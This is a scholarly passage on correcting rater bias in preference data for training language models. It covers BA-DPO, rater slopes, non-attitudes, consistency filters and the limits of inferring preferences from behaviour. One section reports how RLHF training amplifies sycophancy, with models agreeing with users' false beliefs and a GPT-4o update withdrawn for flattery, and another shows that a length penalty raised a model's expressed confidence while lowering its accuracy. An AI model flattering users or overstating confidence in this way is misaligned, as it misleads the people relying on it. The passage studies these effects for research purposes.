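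That dataset's developers did not correct for this habit. They averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. A standard measure of agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84. But selecting judgements because they agree is bound to raise agreement, and it may remove careful raters who use the scale unusually along with careless ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same approach.

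Raj's results on training with PEBS are harder to interpret than the prediction results. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. But a rater's offset cancels when that rater compares two responses, so the improvement must have come from the slopes. In a reinforcement learning test with a single pairing of a language model and a reward model, the language model trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed once it had moved some way from its starting point, while the one trained on corrected rewards did not.

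The largest reported gains come from relabelling. Raj used the corrected rewards to decide which response in each pair was better, then trained new models on those labels with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from people outside the training set rose by 8.8 percentage points in one run with a Llama model, and by an average of 12.9 points over seven runs with a Mistral model. Raj does not state the baseline for these gains. Since the correction cannot change which of a rater's two responses scores higher, the uncorrected reward model should have produced almost the same labels. The whole gain might come from replacing inconsistent human choices with a reward model's more consistent ones. Training a second set of models on labels from the uncorrected rewards would test this.

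### What a slope measures

A small slope looks like a habit of staying near the middle of the scale, but it can have another cause. In a least-squares fit, the slope equals

$$a_j = \rho_j\,\frac{\operatorname{SD}_j(y)}{\operatorname{SD}_j(r)},$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the rater's scores and the reward scores. Suppose the reward scores have a standard deviation of 1. One rater's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with the reward, which gives a slope of 5. Another's have a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.2, which also gives a slope of 5. The first rater uses a narrow part of the scale. The second uses a wide range but mostly rewards things that the reward model does not measure.

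In Raj's analysis of PRISM, the real variation between raters' slopes was 15.6 times as large as the variation attributable to noise in their ratings. Raj describes the real variation as mainly a difference in values. The ratio shows that the slopes really differ, but not that values are the main reason, because a lasting habit of using a narrow range of the scale would also produce a high ratio.

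Comparisons cancel a rater's offset but not the slope, so the ambiguity remains. The chance that a rater prefers A becomes $\sigma(a_j(r_A - r_B))$, with the slope $a_j$ now on the scale of the logistic function. If A leads by one unit, a rater with a slope of 2 will choose it 88% of the time and one with a slope of 0.5 will choose it 62% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) treats the slope as the rater's rationality and lets it vary with the rater's characteristics. That name suits a rater who chooses carelessly but not one who reliably prefers a quality that the reward model ignores. Liu and colleagues add that the common version of the model gives each person the same value in every context, so it cannot describe a rater who follows the reward closely on code but not on poetry.

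The scatter around each rater's line is a partial check. In the example, the rater with the narrow range has a scatter of about 9 points and the other about 24. PEBS uses one noise variance for everybody, so it ignores this difference. Even estimating the variance separately for each rater would not distinguish unusual taste from carelessness, since both produce a wide scatter. Having raters score the same items again would help, because a rater with unusual but settled tastes should repeat the same surprising scores.

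## Correcting raters' leanings in comparisons

Some raters reliably favour long answers, neat formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. A leaning is the extra credit a rater gives to any response with a certain feature, whatever its quality. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the qualities of two responses. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that has the feature and 0 for one that lacks it, and let $\theta_j$ be rater $j$'s leaning. If the rater also has an offset $c_j$, the difference between the rater's impressions of the two responses is

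$$(r_A + c_j + \theta_j g_A) - (r_B + c_j + \theta_j g_B) = r_A - r_B + \theta_j(g_A - g_B).$$

A rater's constant offset cancels in a comparison, as before, but a leaning for or against a feature cancels only if both responses have the feature or neither does. A leaning for or against length remains when a rater compares a long answer with a short one, much as the magnitude equation remained when an observer timed a bright star and a faint one.

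BARP, short for "bias-aware ranker from pairwise comparisons", puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r_A - r_B + \theta_j(g_A - g_B)\big).$$

Suppose answer A is long, answer B is short, and A is worse by 0.5. A rater with no leaning would choose A 38% of the time. A rater with a leaning of 1.0 towards long answers sees A as 0.5 better and chooses it 62% of the time. A standard reward model trained on that rater's choices would score A 0.5 higher than B.

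BARP's developers applied it to crowd workers' judgements of which of two photographed people was older, a question with a known answer. The gender leanings it estimated were related to the workers' errors on pairs of a man and a woman, but had no clear relation to their errors on same-gender pairs, where a gender leaning should cancel out.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add the same term to DPO. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability the language model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the starting model gave it, the implied reward is

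$$r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Bias-adjusted DPO, or BA-DPO, adds the leaning to the difference in implied rewards and estimates it during training. Developers then discard the leaning and keep the language model.

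The adjustment changes how much each vote counts. In DPO, a vote pushes the model towards the chosen response in proportion to the probability that the formula gave the other response. Without a leaning in the formula, both responses have a probability of 50% at the start of training. If A, the long answer, wins 62 of 100 votes, the pushes add up to $62 \times 0.5 = 31$ towards A and $38 \times 0.5 = 19$ towards B. With a leaning of 1.0, a vote for A has a probability of 73% and counts 0.27, while a vote for B counts 0.73. The totals become about 17 towards A and 28 towards B, so the model moves towards B, the better answer, even though most votes went to A.

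Giving a reward model extra information about features does not by itself correct for raters' leanings. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to reward models, including a response's length and whether it was a refusal. The best model then scored 0.84 at predicting human choices (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while no model had reached 0.74 without the features. But the features stayed in the reward, so a language model trained on it would still learn to produce whatever the raters favoured.

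### What the votes leave open

In the example, the leaning was known to be 1.0. In practice, developers have to estimate it from the same votes as the quality of the responses, and Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes determine only part of it. For any number $k$, one can add $k$ to the quality of every response that has the feature, subtract $k$ from every rater's leaning, and leave all the probabilities unchanged:

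$$(r_A + k g_A) - (r_B + k g_B) + (\theta_j - k)(g_A - g_B) = r_A - r_B + \theta_j(g_A - g_B).$$

Here are three accounts of two raters who compare a long answer with a short one:

| Long answer's lead in quality | First rater's leaning | Second rater's leaning | First rater chooses long | Second rater chooses long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 62% | 52% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 62% | 52% |
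| +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 62% | 52% |

The first rater favours length by 0.4 more than the second in every row. But the long answer is worse in the first row and better in the last, and no number of votes from these raters could show which row is right. Astronomers had the same problem when they compared observers using shared stars.

Comparing two long answers or two short ones does not help correct raters' leanings, because it only ranks answers within each group. Only pairs of one long and one short answer connect the two rankings, and the raters' leanings affect every such pair.

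As with observers, we can estimate even the differences between raters' leanings from the votes only if chains of shared mixed pairs connect all the raters. A rater who chose the long answer in every mixed pair is also a problem, because that rater's best-fitting leaning is infinite.

Like an astronomer's constant error, each rater's leaning has a shared part and an individual part, $\theta_j = \bar\theta + \varepsilon_j$. The votes determine the individual part $\varepsilon_j$ but not the shared part $\bar\theta$, which is the average leaning. A model trained on everyone's votes will learn this average leaning and, as Cattell warned, adding more raters will not remove it.

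### Choosing a zero point

Developers therefore need an anchor for how often the model should use the feature, and Ferrara and colleagues describe two. The first is the starting model's rate, which training should leave about the same. The second is a target rate, such as signing half of all letters with a woman's name.

The choice has a large effect on the trained model. Moving an amount $k$ from the leanings into the reward multiplies the model's odds of using the feature by $e^{k/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, moving 0.34 changes the odds by a factor of 30. That could reduce how often a model signs with a woman's name from 97% to about 50%, and both versions would fit the votes equally well.

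BA-DPO uses the first anchor by default, though its formula doesn't require it. Training starts with the leaning at zero and the language model unchanged. The estimate of the leaning is then updated much faster than the language model, so it absorbs most of the raters' shared preference before the model can. The result depends on this difference in speed. When Ferrara and colleagues made the language model learn four times as fast in a small test, the estimated leaning hardly changed, but the method removed 72% of one unwanted shift instead of 93%, and 55% of another instead of 84%.

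To test the second anchor, they trained a model that DPO had already biased on its own answers with the names swapped, using no new votes and aiming for an even split. The amount calculated from theory reduced the shares of the two favoured kinds of name from 96% and 99% to only about 75%. After calibration, the shares averaged 50% and 47% over three runs.

If developers keep the starting model's rate, they also keep whatever habits it picked up earlier, though for a feature such as length there may be no better option. A target for names is easier to state, but people could still disagree about whether to split names evenly between groups or match each group's share of the population. Developers cannot use the votes to choose a target, because the votes fit every target equally well. Developers also decide that the feature is a source of bias before they look at any votes.

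Outside evidence could replace part of this choice. If a few raters are known to have no leaning, their votes show how good the long answers are, and comparing other raters with them gives those raters' absolute leanings. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this but have not tried it. Pairs in which an expert has padded an answer without improving it could also reveal absolute leanings, much as artificial stars did for astronomers.

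### Names in a signature

To know how much bias there was to remove, Ferrara and colleagues planted it. They took 7,177 pairs of responses and signed most of them with first names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then cast four votes on each pair. On average they leaned by about 1 point towards women's names and by about the same amount towards names common among Black Americans, although a third of them leaned slightly the other way on race. The table shows the probability that each model gave to the favoured names, and how much of DPO's shift BA-DPO removed when it estimated one leaning per feature for all raters:

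| Language model and favoured names | Starting model | DPO | BA-DPO | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters: women's | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters: Black | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters: women's | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters: Black | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

The disagreement about race helps explain the lowest figure. Opposing votes partly cancelled out, so the leaning appeared to be 0.70 in the pooled votes, although the raters' average was 1.13. BA-DPO estimated this leaning at between 0.62 and 0.68 on the smaller model, and the language model learned some of the remainder.

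These are favourable conditions, because the simulated raters voted by exactly the formula that the method assumes. The table also gives probabilities over 89 names, not the signatures a user would see. When a language model writes, its software usually drops the least likely continuations, which exaggerates small differences in probability. Many of the Black names begin with the same few letters, which made those openings likely, so even the balanced starting model put Black names on 79% of the answers it signed. The share was almost 100% with DPO and 91% with BA-DPO, so by this measure BA-DPO removed less than half of the shift.

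### Real raters and longer answers

MultiPref provides a test with real people. It contains 10,461 comparisons, each with votes from four of 227 raters. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and long responses won 73% of the votes in such pairs.

They compared BA-DPO with three other methods. R-DPO builds a fixed penalty for length into training. SamPO calculates both responses' rewards from the same number of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Group-DRO gives more weight to whichever raters the model currently fits worst. The table shows the results for the smaller language model:

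| Method | Average answer in tokens | Share of DPO's added length removed | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | | |
| DPO | 385 | 0% | 0.126 |
| BA-DPO, one leaning for everyone | 341 | 45% | 0.019 |
| BA-DPO, one leaning per rater | 335 | 51% | 0.001 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 77% | −0.040 |
| SamPO | 421 | −38% | 0.088 |
| Group-DRO | 390 | −6% | 0.122 |

The accuracy gap measures how much a model relies on length. It is the model's accuracy in predicting new votes on pairs that differ in length, minus its accuracy on pairs that do not. R-DPO removed the most length, but its negative gap means it had begun to favour short answers. SamPO made answers even longer than DPO did. Group-DRO changed little because it relies on disagreement between raters, which a shared leaning does not cause. On the larger model, DPO added 68 tokens and BA-DPO removed 46 to 50% of them.

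Removing half of the added length may be enough, because longer answers are sometimes better and there is no reason to think all of the added length was bias. A gap near zero does not prove that the correction was right either. If the longer answers in MultiPref were better on average, an accurate reward would score them somewhat higher and would therefore predict votes better on pairs that differ in length.

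In an earlier set of runs, DPO correctly predicted 52% of votes on pairs of answers with similar lengths and 64% on the other pairs. BA-DPO with one shared leaning predicted 52% and 53%, respectively. Most of what this small model had learned about these raters' votes was that they liked long answers, and after the correction its predictions were little better than chance.

### One leaning or many

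Estimating a separate leaning for each rater hardly changed the trained model. In the signature test, using sixty leanings per feature instead of one changed the results by only about 0.01. The trained model has no record of who its raters were, so it cannot favour women's names for one rater and men's names for another. Only the raters' average leaning can affect its answers, and a single parameter is enough to estimate that.

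The estimates of individual leanings were still accurate, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the planted values. On pairs that differed in race, they predicted 75% of the raters' new votes, compared with 65% for the shared leaning. For the third of raters who leaned the other way on race, the individual estimates predicted 69% of votes, while the shared leaning did no better than chance. Developers who want to find or retrain unusual raters therefore have good reason to model individuals.

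Individual leanings could also affect the trained model if developers assign work unevenly. Suppose the raters who most like long answers judge all the medical questions. Correcting for the average leaning would then undercorrect the medical answers and overcorrect the rest. Random assignment prevented this in both datasets.

Modelling individual raters badly can be worse than not modelling them at all. Ferrara and colleagues also tried giving each of the 227 MultiPref raters a separate leaning with no shared average. This removed only 17% of the added length, and 16% when they shuffled the raters' identities. Each leaning was estimated from only one person's votes, so the average leaning rose too slowly and the language model learned most of the bias first. The successful version estimated a shared average from everyone's votes and then each rater's departure from it.

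### Features that nobody declared

BA-DPO corrects only the features that developers declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared gender but not race in the signature test, Black names stayed at 99%, and the method removed only 28% of the shift towards women's names. The model had concentrated on the names of Black women, so the uncorrected leaning towards Black names also favoured women's names.

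Correcting one feature can also make another worse. At the strength its developers published, R-DPO cut answers on MultiPref to 138 tokens, less than half the starting length. But the share of answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, rose to 70%, compared with 62% for DPO.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a less visible example. They trained a Llama model by RLHF with a penalty on length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed, so the penalty caused the problem. Expressing confidence had also raised the reward, and it became more effective, relative to length, once length was penalized.

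Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that worked, one that moved the bias to another feature and one that went too far can all get the same scores when developers test the corrected reward model on a fixed set of existing responses. To tell them apart, developers have to train a model with the correction and then measure several features of what it writes. The published results for the 30 correction methods in Lamparth and colleagues' survey were not enough to show that any of them had removed a bias without creating another. BA-DPO's tests on length and formatting do not show this either, because they did not measure how confident or agreeable the corrected models were.

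### How training amplifies a leaning

When two signed responses differed only in the name, the planted raters chose the favoured name about 70% of the time, but DPO raised the probability of those names to between 96% and 99%. This happens because preference training converts the raters' proportions into a difference in reward and then optimises for high reward, rather than reproducing the proportions. A 70% vote corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.85. In the ideal case with $\lambda = 0.1$, that lead would multiply the odds by $e^{8.5}$, or nearly 5,000, though the actual training stopped well short of this.

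*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the same process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports an earlier finding from Anthropic's comparison data that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

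Suppose a starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If the reward model scores agreement 0.2 points higher than correction and $\lambda$ is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, and the rate of agreement rises to 65%. If correction scores 0.2 points higher, the rate falls to 3%. If the starting model never agreed with the false belief, the rate would stay at zero in both cases.

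Responses vary in their scores, and the effect of strong training depends mostly on the highest ones. Suppose one agreeing response in ten scores 1, the other agreeing responses score 0, and every correction scores 0.2. Corrections then average 0.2 and agreeing responses average 0.1. Weaker training, with $\lambda = 1$, reduces the odds of agreement by 4%. Stronger training, with $\lambda = 0.2$, multiplies them by 5.8, because the model learns to produce the rare agreeing response that scores 1. Training can therefore make a language model more sycophantic even when the reward model gives honest responses higher scores on average.

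To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Next, they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others.

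Using raters with opposing views may not cancel this leaning, because raters who like supportive answers may reward agreement with a user on either side of an argument. Other raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference makes sycophancy worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, as PRISM's participants and Arena's users do, but nobody has tested the conjecture.

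Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. In the example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is $0.2 \times \log 5.8$, or about 0.35 points. Like BA-DPO's default, this penalty keeps the starting model's rate. But when a user's belief is false, there is a right answer, so developers have good reason to aim for less agreement than the starting model showed. To do that, they would need a reliable way to detect agreement and to tell which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues have not tested their penalty in training.

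### Giving suspect choices less weight

A rival approach leaves out the leaning and changes how seriously training takes each vote. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each vote its own rationality, the slope $a$ in $\sigma(a(r_A - r_B))$. A model judge estimates the probability $D_i$ that the response chosen in vote $i$ reflects a cognitive bias, and the rationality is then

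$$a_i = \sigma\big(s(d - D_i)\big),$$

where $d$ is a threshold and $s$ controls how sharply the value falls around it. With $d = 0.5$ and $s = 10$, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a rationality of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05.

Suppose three of four raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With the rationality fixed at 1, the reward model scores the correct answer 1.1 points below the biased one. Lowering the rationality to 0.5 for everyone only stretches the scale, widening the gap to 2.2 points. The method works by giving votes on the same question different rationality values. If the three biased votes get 0.05 and the correct one gets 0.95, the correct answer moves about 2.5 points ahead.

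Horter and colleagues tested this correction on a large set of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a biased and an unbiased answer, and they marked the biased one as preferred three times out of four. The model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed rationality, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted values.

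The gain depended heavily on how well the model judge recognised the biased answer. For 21 kinds of bias, the judge recognised it more than 85% of the time, and the trained model improved by more than 80 percentage points over the one with fixed rationality. For four kinds, the judge did little better than chance, and the improvement was at most one percentage point. The votes were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on ordinary comparisons, where people's votes reflect both mistakes and real preferences.

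BA-DPO can correct only for leanings toward features that developers have declared, and it estimates the size of each leaning from the votes and the anchor. Variable rationality can respond to biases that no simple feature describes, but whose vote counts then depends on the model judge. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method for errors that psychologists have studied for decades. In those cases, recognising the biased choice is often almost the same as recognising the wrong answer. When raters compare two poems, however, there may be no wrong answer, and a model judge that marked down every vote for the longer poem could be replacing the raters' taste with its own.

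## Bias or legitimate difference

A rater who prefers the longer of two poems may have skimmed both, or may like long poems. Subtracting that rater's tendency to favor length would correct a mistake in the first case but discard a preference in the second.

### Fifty postcards

In *On the Variability of Individual Judgment* (1908), the psychologist Frederic Lyman Wells proposed a way to separate matters of fact from matters of taste using only people's judgements. On a question of fact, everyone's judgements should scatter around the same right answer, so ten judgements by one person should vary about as much as one judgement each from ten people. But if the question is one of taste, each person's judgements should cluster around their own standard.

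Wells asked five people to rank 50 souvenir postcards of scenery by preference. They did this five times, a week apart, so that they would forget their earlier rankings. One woman put the same card last every time and was surprised to learn it. On average, a person's placement of a card differed from their own average for that card by 4.7 places. Wells then combined one ranking from each of the five with single rankings from five other people. In these ten rankings, placements differed from the group's average by 10.5 places. Random rankings would have differed by about 12, so the group agreed very little.

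Each ranking counts for more in an average of five than in an average of ten, so it tends to lie closer to the average of five. After allowing for this, different people's rankings still varied about 2.1 times as much as one person's own rankings did. If the two kinds of variation combine like independent errors, roughly three quarters of the variance between people ($1 - 1/2.1^2$) came from steady differences in taste.

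People agreed much more about colours. Ten people ranked 28 pairs of coloured silks by how different the two colours looked, and they differed from the group's average by 2.4 places, where random rankings would give about 6.5. For a task with a measurable answer, Wells had people rank six boxes weighing 51 to 61 grams. One person who ranked them repeatedly varied by 0.82 places before practice improved the results. Four healthy subjects varied from one another by 0.64 places, and six hospital patients by 0.93. Wells concluded that judgements lie on a continuum from objective to subjective, and that comparing the variation within one person to the variation among people shows roughly where a task belongs.

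A constant error can mislead this test. Bessel and Walbeck differed by 1.041 seconds, so each was about half a second from their joint average, while a careful observer's single readings scattered by less than 0.2 seconds. By Wells's measure, timing a star would be more subjective than choosing a postcard. Wells knew of this problem, and wrote that the most self-consistent judges are the most reliable only "in the absence of constant error". He had seen constant errors with the weights, where one person regularly judged the 53-gram box too light and another judged it too heavy, and he could not explain why.

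The test can also fail in the other direction. If people have no opinion and answer at random, each person's repeated answers differ as much as answers from different people, which is the pattern Wells expected for a question of fact. The total amount of disagreement would distinguish random answers from judgments of fact, since people judging a clear fact should mostly agree.

### Answers without opinions

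Survey researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should look for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine raters' preferences.

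They looked in PRISM for people who had rated the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They sorted these into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one person's ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
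| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

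Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix tasks that people misunderstand. They would apply methods designed for disagreement only to genuine preferences.

The counts do not show how common non-attitudes are among raters in general, because all 44 cases were already inconsistent. The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment of whether an answer gave people anything to have a preference about. A rater might have scored the same greeting differently because the other answers on the screen were better or worse.

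Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, while 20% of the 683 pairs in their narrower comparison conflicted. The 56% figure appears to come from a much larger set of pairs, matched by their prompts. PRISM showed people up to four answers to the same prompt, so many of these pairs probably contain different answers, which a person could reasonably score differently.

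*PluriHarms* contains no exact repeats, so the comparison used three pairs of prompts judged to have the same meaning. A person's two ratings of a pair were within 15 points of each other about 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in a piece of software. Between its two versions, 22% of people changed their ratings by more than 30 points, but the average harm rating only moved from 48.2 to 49.3 because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled.

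Another pair of questions was about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one person rated the two versions 100 and 0. The average rating also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7. Only the first version mentioned ignoring alarms, so some raters may have noticed a real difference in meaning.

### What a filter removes

To measure each *PluriHarms* rater's inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. They divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings:

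$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the same size}}.$$

A low ratio means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher than the others. Each group is half of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

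The abstract also reports that filtering reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. That figure apparently adds the reversals from two simulations with panels of five raters. Using only the more consistent raters reversed 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent raters reversed 11 verdicts.

These results show that the choice of raters matters, but the ratio is a poor measure of whether someone has real preferences. *PluriHarms* deliberately includes both mild and serious prompts. Suppose five prompts about privacy range from choosing a strong password to tracking a former partner. A rater who scores all five at 80 has a ratio of zero, while one who scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may have a high ratio despite judging them more carefully. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may also have given lower scores because they thought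 a sensitive topic was not harmful in itself, and filtering them out would then remove that opinion along with any noise.

Age, politics and other personal traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so the filter would probably not remove any one demographic group much more than others. It could still remove people who share a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

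Filters that remove raters for disagreeing with the majority are riskier. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested ways of removing spammers, people who answer without doing the task, from datasets of subjective judgements. Most of the methods assume that spammers answer randomly, and they worked far better on random answers than on repeated ones, such as always choosing "no". But real spammers were often less random than honest raters, so the filters could keep spammers and remove honest raters with unusual opinions.

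A Dawid–Skene analysis has a similar weakness. If a fifth of raters sincerely think a kind of joke is harmful and the rest do not, it will estimate high error rates for the minority. *NUTMEG* (2025) instead estimates separate answers for different groups of raters. It could recover a minority's answers even when the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. When spam rose from 0% to 25%, its accuracy for the minority fell by 4.2% on average. It needs enough minority raters on each item, because a single unusual answer could be either a different opinion or spam.

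Academic publishing gives researchers a reason to use such filters anyway. In interviews for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), people who build datasets said that reviewers may treat low agreement as a sign of poor data, even when the dataset is meant to record disagreement.

Checking whether people agree with themselves is fairer to minorities than checking whether they agree with others, but it won't catch someone who always answers "no". Developers therefore also need a few items for which "no" is plainly wrong.

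### What behaviour cannot settle

A rater who gives the same answer every time might have a settled preference or a settled bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour can separate the two without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The person's behaviour is then

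$$\pi = p(R).$$

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner, which is the process that turns what a person wants into choices. Suppose a rater always chooses the more flattering answer. The rater may want flattery and choose well, want accuracy and be fooled by flattery, or dislike flattery and always choose the opposite of what they want. All three accounts predict the same choices, so observing more of them won't show which account is right.

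The third account is far-fetched, but one can build it for anybody. Define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so that it treats each want as its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi,$$

and reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. When Ferrara and colleagues estimated leanings, the votes left one number undetermined for each feature, and an anchor could supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the entire reward undetermined, because they allow any planner at all.

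Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably lead to the right one. The reversed account takes hardly any more information to write down than the original. An account in which the person wants nothing and only follows a list of habits can also be very simple, since any explanation that generates the behaviour can generate the list. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a sensible account is probably more complex than these, because it also has to specify which choices are mistakes.

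They offer this last step as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated account of someone's mind could still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour. Physicists can also construct empty theories, such as a law that lists everything that happens, and they still use simplicity to choose between theories. But correct predictions are often enough for a physicist, while a developer who wants to satisfy raters has to choose between accounts that predict the same votes but imply different choices of model.

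That choice requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People routinely make such assumptions about each other. If a student plans to finish a paper in two weeks but misses the deadline a month later, people don't conclude that the student wanted to miss it.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two ways of adding assumptions. One was to learn a person's biases on tasks where the person's goal is known, then apply them to other tasks. The other was to assume that people choose nearly as well as possible. Their simulated people moved around small maps containing rewards and hazards. Some planned only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the chance of slipping. Learning the bias could work better than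 assuming the wrong one, but the imprecision of the neural network used to learn it outweighed the benefit.

Learning a person's biases from tasks with known goals is like measuring an astronomer's error with artificial stars. In both cases, the bias may be different on the real task. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, but they acknowledge that people probably have different biases on different tasks.

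A bias can even be useful if developers know what it is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who could reach one of two rewards by passing close to a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from the choice which one they want. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can therefore learn what the person wants, but one who assumes the person is rational could misunderstand the choice.

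### What to do with disagreement

Correcting raters to a standard makes most sense when developers can defend the standard without relying on the raters' votes. For example, developers can check two summaries of different lengths against the original article and find that only one contradicts it. Correction is harder to justify when raters are judging humour or how much risk a person should accept.

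Personalisation keeps a separate standard for each person. In *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's harm ratings of 100 prompts as examples and asked it to predict that person's ratings of 50 others. The predictions were off by an average of 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when the examples were the group's average ratings and 26 when there were no examples. GPT-5 did almost exactly as well.

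The personal examples reduced the error by about 23%. Raj's linear correction reduced error by 9.66% on the same dataset. The measures and baselines differed, but the models probably learned more than how severe each person was. They did not need to learn whether a person's ratings were reasonable, so a personalised model can reproduce a rater's prejudices and misunderstandings as accurately as their values. It also needs many judgements from each person, and it cannot settle questions that need one answer for everyone, such as a public website's rule on abuse.

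A third approach is to predict the whole range of opinion with distributional reward models, which give each response a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. Developers can partly infer this spread from which comparisons a response wins. A response that half of people love and half hate will win about half its comparisons, whether its opponents are good or bad, while a mediocre response that everyone sees the same way will beat the bad ones and lose to the good ones. Developers could then avoid responses that a large minority strongly dislikes, even if those responses have high average scores.

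But people who choose at random also produce a 50% win rate against every opponent. Without rater codes and repeated items, a model could misclassify a lack of opinion as a deep division.

### Choosing a voting rule

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how groups combine individual preferences into one decision, take disagreement as their starting point. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes an influential version of this view from Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that developers should choose a principled way to combine many preferences rather than look for one true preference.

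Developers who train a standard reward model have already chosen one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that the Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A response's Borda score is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. For $m$ candidates that raters compare equally often, the best-fitting rewards satisfy

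$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}\sigma(r_y - r_z) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z}P(y \succ z)$$

for every response $y$, where a response ties with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda score, and the left-hand side rises whenever $r_y$ rises, so the two rankings must be the same. This result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. A real one has to generalise from limited data and may not match the Borda ranking exactly.

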